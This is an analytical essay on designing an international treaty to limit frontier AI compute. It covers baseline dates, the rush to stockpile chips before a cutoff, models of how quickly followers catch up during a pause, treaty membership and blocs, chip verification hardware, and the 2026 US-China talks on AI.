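|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% in 2045 |
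| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% in 2047 |

Developed countries could not change their baselines, because the years used to set them had already passed. Other countries could still raise theirs by using more HFCs, though each baseline also includes a fixed allowance based on the country's past limits for an older group of chemicals. India had asked for an even later start. India and China both joined in 2021, so the separate schedules were at least acceptable to the countries they were designed for.

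The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed a different kind of delay. Members had to stop making chemical weapons as soon as the treaty bound them, but those with stockpiles had ten years from 1997 to destroy them. Interim deadlines required them to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven. The other members could grant a country up to five more years to finish, until April 2012. The United States and Russia both used the full extension and still missed the deadline, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven.

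The other members asked for new completion dates and regular reports. They could be patient because inspectors were monitoring the stockpiles, which were shrinking and could not legally grow. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the countries with extra time could build new factories before their deadlines.

It would be safer for an AI treaty to allow extra time for dismantling chips than for buying them. But a data centre awaiting closure can still be used to train models, whereas a sealed sarin shell does no harm in storage. The Washington treaty handled this problem well by requiring most condemned ships to lose their guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment within six months, while giving their owners eighteen months to finish scrapping them. Inspectors could similarly disconnect AI chips first and dispose of them later.

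### Letting members in gradually

Founders of a treaty can also delay admission itself. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that an international group often achieves deeper cooperation if it starts with the countries that want it most and admits others later, as their preferences move closer to the founders'.

Suppose four countries want to cut their AI computing power by 80% and five want to cut it by 40%. If all nine write a treaty together and decide by majority vote, they will settle on 40%. If the four start alone, they can choose 80% and require a two-thirds majority to weaken it. When the other five join, they will be one vote short of the six needed to weaken it, so the 80% cut remains.

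The five still need a reason, such as access to chips, to join a treaty stricter than they would like. The founders also need a voting rule that protects the original terms. With simple majority voting, the newcomers could cut the target to 40% as soon as they joined.

The countries keenest on limiting AI may have no frontier developers, while the United States and China may be among the most reluctant. Starting with the keenest countries could therefore produce a strict treaty that restrains almost no frontier developers. If a single developer could cause the danger, the founders would have to admit the countries capable of the most harm first, even if this meant weaker rules at the start.

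### Agreements that expire

Harstad gives a reason to use short agreements when important countries are missing. Members of an incomplete group may not want to commit for decades to terms meant for a few countries. If they sign for a short period, they can negotiate a new agreement once the absent countries are ready to join.

In his climate model, short agreements discourage investment in clean energy, and the prospect of this can persuade countries to join. A country that has invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to make bigger cuts in the next negotiation. Each country foresees this and invests less before the talks, which economists call a hold-up problem. A country that stays out causes the rest to sign a short agreement, and then suffers from their low investment along with everyone else.

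This threat can support a treaty with more than the three members that simpler models allow. In Harstad's model, a country prefers to stay in a treaty of *m* members only if

*m* ≤ 3 + 2*δ*/(*χ* − *δ*).

Here *δ* is the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now, and *χ* is the cost of investing in clean energy relative to the cost of using less energy. The formula sets a limit only if *χ* is larger than *δ*. If *δ* is 0.9, the limit is four members when *χ* is 2 and nine when *χ* is 1.2. The treaty also can't be so large that losing one member hardly matters, because the others would then sign a long agreement without that member and the threat would disappear.

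The result depends on when countries invest and negotiate. Harstad cites a later model with a different order of events. In that model, short agreements cause no hold-up problem, and the treaty stays small. An AI treaty also has no clear equivalent of clean energy. The closest may be research into safer systems that could replace the forbidden ones. A government that expected new talks might neglect this research so it could argue that a stricter limit would be too hard to meet.

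Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement, after which members would agree on conditions for relaxing its limits, extend it by two years or end it. He acknowledges that developers who expected it to end could spend the final months preparing to expand. Governments might then have to restrict those preparations as well as training.

Harstad thinks that instead of letting their commitments lapse, members can do better by scheduling new talks and keeping the old limits in force until they agree on new ones. A country that has not prepared to live within those limits will then be in a weak bargaining position, which gives it a reason to invest in advance. But any member that likes the old limits can keep them by refusing to agree. If those limits favoured the first countries to build AI, latecomers would have gained nothing from the promise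 of new talks.

### The rush before a cutoff

An announced cutoff gives countries a reason to build before it. Suppose governments announce that in 24 months every country must stop adding AI chips but may keep those it has by then. A country that doubles its computing power every six months will double it four times before the cutoff and enter the treaty with 16 times as much as it had at the announcement.

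Whether it should do so depends partly on its rival. Suppose the leader starts with 10 units of computing power and a follower with 1. The table shows how much each would have when the limit took effect.

| | Follower stops at once | Follower keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops at once | Leader 10, follower 1 | Leader 10, follower 16 |
| Leader keeps doubling | Leader 160, follower 1 | Leader 160, follower 16 |

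The leader keeps its tenfold advantage whether both stop or both keep building, but if both build, they have to pay for more chips and the world has 16 times as much computing power. Yet each has a reason to keep building whatever the other does. The follower can overtake a leader that stops, and it needs to build to avoid falling further behind one that doesn't.

Some of this growth would have happened without the announcement. If both countries would have doubled their computing power every six months anyway, the announcement has failed to slow them but has not sped them up. If they would otherwise have doubled it once a year, they would have had four times their starting stock after two years, and the announcement has led them to reach sixteen times instead.

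Chip supply would limit a real rush, since the world's few advanced fabs could not increase output 16-fold in two years. Governments would compete for the available chips, and the richest or best connected would get most of them. Buildings would be less of an obstacle. Finke notes that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and that one company completed a frontier facility in around four months. Two years' notice would therefore leave plenty of time to house any chips a country could buy.

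Developers could also use the waiting period to train models. A country whose computing power doubled steadily every six months could do about as many calculations before the cutoff as it would have done in 130 months at its original rate. If the treaty let developers keep models they had already trained, they would have good reason to finish one last, very large training run, and removing chips later would not undo it.

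Some of the stockpiling might be secret. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban could buy chips in advance to keep some unmonitored computing power after it took effect. A limit based on current holdings at least encourages governments to declare their chips, because each declared chip raises their allowance. Under a low cap that was the same for everyone, a government would do better to hide its surplus.

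### Which baseline would work best?

Negotiators could reduce the rush by setting a cutoff date that has already passed, stopping growth immediately, or promising latecomers room to grow. Each option has a different weakness.

| Rule | Fairness | How easily inspectors could check it | Effect on building beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated baseline | Favours countries that built early | Depends on records of past holdings | Recent purchases earn no extra allowance |
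| Immediate standstill | Favours whoever leads when it starts | Large new projects are visible, but hidden chips are not | No time to build after the announcement, but a reason to build when talks seem likely |
| Cap that rises for latecomers | Lets followers catch up | Inspectors must check changing limits in more countries | Followers have less reason to rush, but leaders may still stockpile |

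A backdated baseline is the best protection against a rush to buy. In the example, the leader would keep 10 units and the follower 1, however much they had bought after the baseline date. But the NPT's negotiators only needed to know who had exploded a bomb, and the negotiators in Washington could list ships by name. AI chips are much harder to count in retrospect, since researchers have located only a small share of them. China would also have to admit to smuggling before it could claim an allowance for smuggled chips.

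Governments must also believe that the cutoff date will hold. A powerful country that had bought a million chips after that date might refuse to give them up, and the others might accept a higher limit rather than have no treaty. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and India eventually got access to civilian nuclear trade despite missing the NPT's cutoff by seven years. Governments that remember such exceptions may keep buying chips in the hope of getting an exception themselves.

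An immediate standstill would be easier to enforce on AI chips than it was on ships, because most of the chips come from a few suppliers. If the governments that control those suppliers stopped deliveries on the day they announced the talks, few countries could build up large new stocks. China could still get chips from its own fabs, so it would have to halt that supply too. But a long standstill would limit followers to the chips they had that day, and they would probably come to resent it as Japan resented its naval ratio.

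A rising cap would be the easiest for followers to accept, but the most dangerous if the permitted amount of computing power was already risky. If the follower in the example could double its chips every year while the leader stayed at 10 units, it would catch up in a little over three years. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, both countries could by then train models that would take almost 40 times as much computing power with today's methods. The Montreal Protocol avoided a similar problem because every country's limit on CFCs eventually fell to almost nothing. An AI treaty would likewise have to make leaders cut their computing power towards the followers' level, instead of letting followers catch up.

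The most promising combination is an immediate stop to new chip deliveries, allowances based on each country's holdings at an earlier date, and supervised access to computing power for countries with small allowances. The stop would prevent a last-minute rush to buy chips, and supervised access would give latecomers some of the benefits of AI without more chips of their own. Governments could prepare by recording their chips every year, well before agreeing on limits. Negotiators could later choose one of those years as the baseline, and countries would gain less from a sudden burst of buying if they did not know which year would be chosen.

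## If the leaders paused, how soon could others catch up?

If a treaty stopped the leading developers, the time a follower would need to reach their level (its catch-up time) could differ a good deal from its current lag. The best Chinese models lag the frontier by roughly four to eight months, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered, and there is less left to learn from them as China gets closer.

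Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a mathematical model on this idea to ask how long two rival countries could keep up a joint pause.

### From lag to catch-up time

The follower in the model makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. It also learns from the leader, which closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

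*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* = *δG*/*a* is the ratio of what the follower gains from the leader to what it gains from its own research when the halt begins.

Suppose a follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. Measured in months of progress at that pace, the gap is 6 and the follower gains 1 each month. If 0.8 of that gain comes from the leader and 0.2 from the follower's own research, then *u* is 4, *δ* is about 0.13, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months.

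| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from the leader | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than half of the gap in the first four months and takes eight more to close the rest.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes it and the lag from the AI Futures Project, then chooses the model's other values to fit them. In the full version of the model, where research speeds up over time, those values imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Nobody has measured that share. For a six-month lag, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 8.3 months if the share is half, and six months if the follower learns nothing from the leader.

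A leader that slows down is much safer than one that stops. In the example, the follower's own research moves at a fifth of the old pace, so it could never overtake a leader that kept moving at least that fast. But the lead would still shrink, leaving the leader less time to react if it later had to stop.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

In a joint pause, the gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that secretly resumes development after two years therefore starts with the same model it had when the pause began but far more computing power. The time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

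The other country has to discover the secret programme and restart its own before that time runs out. To find out whether both countries would accept the necessary monitoring, Gan gives each outcome a value:

- 2.5 for each country if both pause
- 1.0 for each if both race
- 3.2 for a country that secretly advances without an answer from its rival
- 0.6 for the rival that stays paused

If inspectors discover a secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both race, so the cheating country gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, cheating is on average no better than complying, which gives 2.5.

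At the start, inspectors have 12 months to reach that 32%. If the catch-up time halves, they have to work twice as fast, which doubles the burden of inspection in the model. Each country will accept a burden of at most 1.5, the difference in value between pausing together and racing.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of the necessary monitoring | Gain left after paying for it |
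|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Until month 18.9, both countries can do better by keeping the agreement than by racing. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The cutoff depends heavily on the assumptions.

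| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

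After month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, a cheat would not have enough time to catch up before the pause ended.

The last row matters most for the argument about spread. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement with such a follower could begin only if monitoring cost less, for instance half as much as assumed. Export controls that keep a rival short of chips therefore also make a later pause easier to maintain, as long as the rival is still willing to sign.

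In the model, the catch-up time falls during the pause only because computing power grows, so a treaty that stopped chip deliveries as well as training would keep it close to 12 months. Stopping deliveries would also help with a danger that AI Futures Project describes as "dry tinder": if chips piled up during a pause, AI could advance extremely fast once the agreement broke down.

### How much the dates can tell us

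Gan says that the payoffs are assumed, the calibration is illustrative, and no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The reasoning behind it is more solid. More chips shorten the time to respond, so detection must be faster and would probably be more expensive.

Deterring a violation is also a much lower standard than preventing one. With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut this to 10%, inspectors would have to work six times as fast. Under the model's assumptions, that would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, over three times what cooperation is worth to it. If a single secret project could cause a catastrophe, a treaty would need more monitoring than the model's minimum.

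The threat to restart may not be believable either. In the main example, a country that discovers cheating would rather race than wait, but that example assumes a fairly low risk of disaster. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather stay paused and let its rival overtake it. Restarting becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

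But a follower that catches up with a paused leader might still lose the race. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full three years, the follower would get ahead for a while. After restarting, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, because its research is much faster. Parrack (2026) makes a similar argument about the real contest in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and estimates the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. A temporary lead would matter most if a country could use it at once, for example in a war.

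The follower might also refuse to join. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This problem is much smaller in the main example, which assumes that each country would end up with half of the strategic control after a race. If the leader could expect 60%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more reason to cheat, and cooperation could be sustained only until month 2.9.

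### What if there are several followers?

Gan's model has only two countries, so applying it to more requires inference. The leaders would have to end their pause before the fastest follower caught up. If three outsiders needed 15, 24 and 40 months to reach the level at which the leaders paused, the leaders could safely pause for less than 15 months, and persuading the two slower outsiders to join would not extend that time. A newcomer that needed ten months would shorten the safe pause to less than ten months.

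If the followers joined, inspectors would have to watch each of them. Suppose the gain from cooperating stayed at 1.5 and each member bore the full cost of monitoring. Watching one follower with a catch-up time of 12 months costs 0.86, so watching two would cost 1.72, which exceeds the gain, and no agreement could begin. If the second follower needed 36 months instead, watching it would add only 0.29, and the total of 1.15 would be less than the gain. The number of followers therefore matters much less than how many of them are close behind. Members could also lower what each of them pays by sharing the cost or using the same inspectors for several countries.

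Followers that stayed out of the agreement would have made no commitments and accepted no monitoring. The leaders could only resume development before the followers caught up, restrict their supply of chips or persuade them to join. The leaders would also have to guess how much time they had, since outsiders need not reveal their progress. Scher and colleagues' figure of a couple of years is only a rough guide.

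Followers can also help each other. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed abilities from American models, other Chinese developers can distil those abilities from its models. During a pause, an outsider that nearly caught up with the leaders could likewise pass its abilities on to everyone behind it, especially if it published its weights.

### Stopping the leader also slows the follower

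The strongest reason to expect others to take longer to catch up is that followers lose their source of new ideas when the leaders stop. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. It cites an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation.

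According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, followers can distill leaders' models, adopt methods that leaders have already shown to work, buy similar training data more cheaply, read published research and steal secrets. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States but would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. It concludes that the United States could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead.

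These estimates support the idea that a follower would progress more slowly alone than it does now. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets from American models, chips and secrets. Only the first kind would keep growing at its own pace if American development halted.

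But the 12-month catch-up time already includes much of this effect, because the follower in the model learns less as the gap closes, so adding it again would be a mistake. The follower would need longer only if the leaders also cut off access to what they had already built. In the earlier example, a follower that learned nothing more after the halt would close the whole gap at 0.2 a month, which would take 30 months instead of 12. Growing computing power would shorten both times.

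Leaders could not cut followers off completely, since followers would keep the data they had collected and the methods they had learned. In Gan's full model, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises that to only 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might do, raises it to 13.5 months.

A treaty's rules could also help outsiders catch up. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would make all AI research public, partly so that each side could check on the other. Countries outside the deal could read that research too. Negotiators would have to decide whether easier verification was worth speeding up everyone else's progress.

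Many national developers would not be serious followers because they mainly adapt the weights of Chinese or American models, and would have to start training their own to get past the level at which the leaders paused.

### An outsider that buys enough chips

Finke considers a more sudden threat, in a scenario where the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the compute used in training. A country outside the agreement that had been far behind then acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre to hold them. Once it finishes the data centre, it will be roughly level with the agreement's leading members.

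Members must be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. Treaties often require a notice period, during which a departing country must keep obeying the rules. Finke recommends four months, roughly the record time for building a frontier data centre. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train above the limit by the time the data centre was ready.

Most outsiders would need much longer. The gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Outsiders would also have to train their models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take, even for a company that already knows the leader's methods.

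Four months is therefore cautious if members notice the construction early, but it leaves no margin if the outsider builds at record speed and members notice late. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict the outsider's chip purchases. If they controlled the chip supply as closely as the draft treaty intends, they might have much more warning.

The same notice period would be far too long for responding to a member that cheated. If a country in Gan's example had to wait four months before restarting, cooperation could be sustained for only about four months instead of 18.9. A treaty would need a faster procedure for responding to violations than for responding to outsiders.

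A short notice period also makes it easier to leave the agreement for other reasons. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. Even one capable outsider could therefore weaken the agreement between the United States and China, because each would have to plan for the other leaving within months.

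## Who would have to sign an AI agreement?

A capable country outside the agreement can force members to plan for an early exit. Negotiators could avoid this by admitting every country that might build frontier AI, but then each of those countries would have to accept the terms. The main proposals differ widely in which countries they include.

| Members | What they would do | How they would treat outsiders | Spread that would break the agreement |
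|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China, followed by their allies | Limit their own developers and check on each other | Press or pay them to follow | A third country that nears the frontier and follows neither power |
| Chip-producing states and approved importers (Belfield) | Regulate frontier developers and track advanced chips | Refuse to sell them large numbers of advanced chips | A supplier of good chips outside the club |
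| NATO states and China (Finke) | Keep training runs below a compute limit | Press them to sign, and leave the agreement if one catches up | An outsider with enough chips for a training run at the limit |
| Nearly every state (Scher and colleagues) | Stop training above a low limit and put almost all AI chips under monitoring | Offer benefits for joining and allow sanctions for refusing | A single state able to train a dangerous model outside the system |

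In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a club of chip-producing countries that would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following its safety rules. Belfield thinks producers would enforce this partly out of self-interest, because a "compute haven" with lax rules could attract developers and undercut their own regulated companies. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part.

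Belfield also argues that importers could not escape the club by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years, though old chips would still be enough to break a strict treaty.

China would probably not belong to the club. Belfield cites its rivalry with the United States, its objections to existing chip controls, and American fears of spying. Leaving China out would make the club easier to form, but one of the two countries with frontier developers would have made no commitments.

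Finke includes China in the agreement but leaves out Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips and memory. He chose this membership as a pessimistic case, to see whether an agreement could survive with capable countries outside it. He thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign, because the members would pressure the rest.

Taiwan complicates any treaty that includes China, because Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and would be unlikely to accept it as an ordinary party. Taiwan might take part under another name, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". Washington could also bind Taiwan's chipmakers through US licensing rules.

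### Ten companies, two governments

About ten companies have models within roughly a year of the frontier. If each had to sign for itself, there would be 45 pairs of signatories that might distrust each other, compared with only one pair if the American and Chinese governments signed for them.

Governments can bind companies in ways they cannot bind other states. In Belfield's scheme, a company would have to notify its government before a very large training run, explain how it protected its model weights, report its large data centres and share the results of safety tests. A company that refused could lose the right to buy advanced chips in bulk. Belfield expects regulators to cope with the work, because only five to ten companies could train frontier models, and each would train one only once or twice a year.

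But companies can also operate abroad. Chinese developers have rented chips in South-East Asia, and American companies build data centres there. The American chip rule of November 2026 exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the new licences for shipping chips to countries such as Malaysia, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The parties to an AI treaty would have to decide whether the company's home government or the host government was responsible for such a data centre. Inspectors would need the host's permission either way, so a treaty may need more governments to sign as companies expand abroad, even if all the developers are American or Chinese.

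Companies can also lobby against an agreement. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry opposed a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have valuable secrets too. To reassure them, Belfield suggests that inspectors could examine a few randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment, without looking at what the chips were computing.

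Even a government that wants to comply may not control everything its companies do. Chinese foam makers used a banned chemical for years after China had promised to give it up. AI models can also be stolen. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs, but not the best state hackers. A government could therefore keep its promise not to release a dangerous model and still have the model's weights stolen.

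Governments are sometimes divided too. Head Topics cites an Associated Press report that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. A foreign government negotiating with the United States would want to know which department's view would prevail.

### Has the world split into two blocs?

If nearly every country followed either the United States or China, the two governments could negotiate for almost everyone. Each now leads an international group concerned with AI.

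China's international AI body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement at home (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

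SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) names 37 of WAICO's members. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union, and most have limited technology of their own. WAICO's priorities are to help developing countries use AI, match suppliers with customers and support the United Nations' work, and they do not include limiting frontier AI.

Pax Silica, the American-led group, aims to secure the supply of chips and of the minerals, energy and equipment needed to make and run them. Seven countries signed the group's declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

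On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The ten were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They called the protection of sensitive technology a shared endeavour and proposed five working groups, including ones on supply chains and security.

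Pax Silica includes many of the countries that Belfield's club would need, but it has a different purpose. Nearly three dozen countries have signed a related statement that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan, the homes of ASML and TSMC, was among the ten countries that signed in November.

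The two groups leave out much of the world. Even if every EU country counts as a member of Pax Silica, these figures add up to fewer than 100 states, compared with 193 in the United Nations. A country could also join both, since WAICO says it is open to any state.

A country can join a US-led group and still face US export controls. Singapore, one of the first seven members of Pax Silica, signed the group's further declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day, the United States announced that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore would need a licence. The same rule covers Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which have signed the WAICO agreement, and Thailand, which is not among the 37 members that SESEC names.

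The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, do not lead disciplined blocs. Malaysia, for example, belongs to the Chinese-led organisation, but its data centres depend on American chips. Neither power could promise that Malaysia would let inspectors into those data centres, and Malaysia could ask both for something in return.

### Chips that two rivals could both trust

A method of checking what AI chips are doing can satisfy two rival sides more easily than several. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device that would include an AI chip and a small security processor. The processor would report what the chip had been used for, or stop it from breaking agreed rules.

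Neither side would trust a processor that the other had designed, because it might contain a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie propose using two processors that follow the same specification, one made by each side. The device would lock if their outputs ever differed, so each processor would protect against secret flaws in the other. In their illustration, the extra hardware raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

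They think this would work best with two blocs. A third bloc that trusted neither of the others might want its own processor, which would add cost and more ways for the device to fail. So if the spread of AI created more independent powers, it could make both bargaining and verification harder.

Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, provided that the blocs did not collude. But if the United States and China agreed by treaty to keep dangerous AI from everyone else, closer cooperation between them would give other countries less reason to trust equipment that only those two had designed.

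### What would the other countries say?

Many countries would object to giving up a capability that others keep. Belfield expects critics to complain that a chip club, like the NPT, unfairly divides countries into those that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large importers that might resent limits on their chips.

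China has made a similar complaint about American policy. The day after the WAICO signing, Xi Jinping called for a fair system of AI governance and warned against defining national security too broadly, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. But under a joint treaty China would be one of the privileged powers, and it would have to justify to WAICO's other members the kind of inequality it now criticises.

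WAICO could also make these countries harder to persuade to sign. If China already gives them training, technology and open models, a treaty that restricts AI has to offer something better. Belfield's proposed agency would inspect its members but also share research and benefits with them. A country that relied on supervised access to an American or Chinese model would still worry that the owner could cut it off during a dispute, so it might want a guarantee of access signed by both powers.

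On sovereignty, Finke argues that governments' views of AI may change quickly, and that they are more likely to break a treaty that doesn't let them withdraw. This is a reason to let small states leave, but it could be as dangerous for a state with a large stock of chips to leave as to refuse to join.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and reports of what they agreed about AI vary in reliability. The table separates what both governments published from what only one side or only the press reported.

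| When | What was reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May | Plans for a protocol to keep the strongest AI from criminals and terrorists | Press report of plans |
| September | A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents | Published by both governments in nearly the same words |
| 10 November | The two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release | Bessent's stated expectation |
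| 19 November | Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Chinese account of the meeting |
| 19 November | Humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI | Bessent's account in a television interview |
| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | Press report |

The statements the United States and China issued in September are the closest thing to an agreed text, but neither limits what either country may build. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that both leaders had accepted the American term, but the Chinese statement did not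 use it.

The agreement on military decisions is less certain. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the Chinese account, Xi said only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but Xi's general wish is much weaker than a shared rule about weapons.

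The evidence is weakest for the "minimum guardrails" reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither Bessent nor the Chinese account used that phrase. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

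These talks have so far produced ways to communicate. They are useful preparation for a treaty, because governments that share testing methods and report accidents may come to agree about the danger. But the talks have not yet required anyone to give up computing power or delay a model.

### Could fear of others bring the leaders together?

The spread of AI might make an agreement easier if it gave the United States and China a shared worry. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, even though they were rivals.

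Suppose each leader loses 2 by restricting chip sales and values keeping dangerous AI out of other hands at 5. If nobody else could build such AI, the restrictions would achieve nothing, and each leader would lose 2. If other countries could build it, but only with imported chips, each leader would gain 3 by cooperating. If those countries learned to make their own chips, each leader would again lose 2 for nothing. Some spread of AI capability can therefore encourage cooperation, but only while the leaders control something that the others need.

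The reported plans of May 2026 fit this idea, since both governments wanted to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists. The later agreements fit it less well. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September announcement also followed weeks of public calls for tighter regulation, which may explain it better than any fear of third countries. No third country is near the frontier, so the effect of that fear has hardly been tested.

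Washington has tried much harder to deny AI to China than to join China in denying it to others. It announced its new limits on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing objected, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). When the country catching up is also the leader's main rival, its progress can lead to tighter controls instead of a deal.

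The leading states could agree to restrict chip sales to others and still race each other, so a shared interest in stopping others would not necessarily limit them. They would have to accept some limits at home, though, because outsiders can get dangerous abilities from the leaders' models. Each government would need to protect its companies' model weights from theft and stop the companies from publishing the most dangerous ones.

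A country with a secure lead might see no need for any agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a future in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it, rather than a treaty, to control AI development everywhere. They rate the risk of misuse as low, because few others would have the technology, but the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high.

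Trump's statements give this idea some support. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. But if he thought guardrails could end that lead, he did not consider it secure. A larger lead might have made him more willing to accept limits, or it might have made him see less need for them.

A third country close to the frontier would be a much better test, because the United States and China would have to choose between stopping it together and competing to have it as an ally. The choice would be hardest if the country were already a partner of one of them, since that government would be restraining a partner and also giving up an advantage over its rival.
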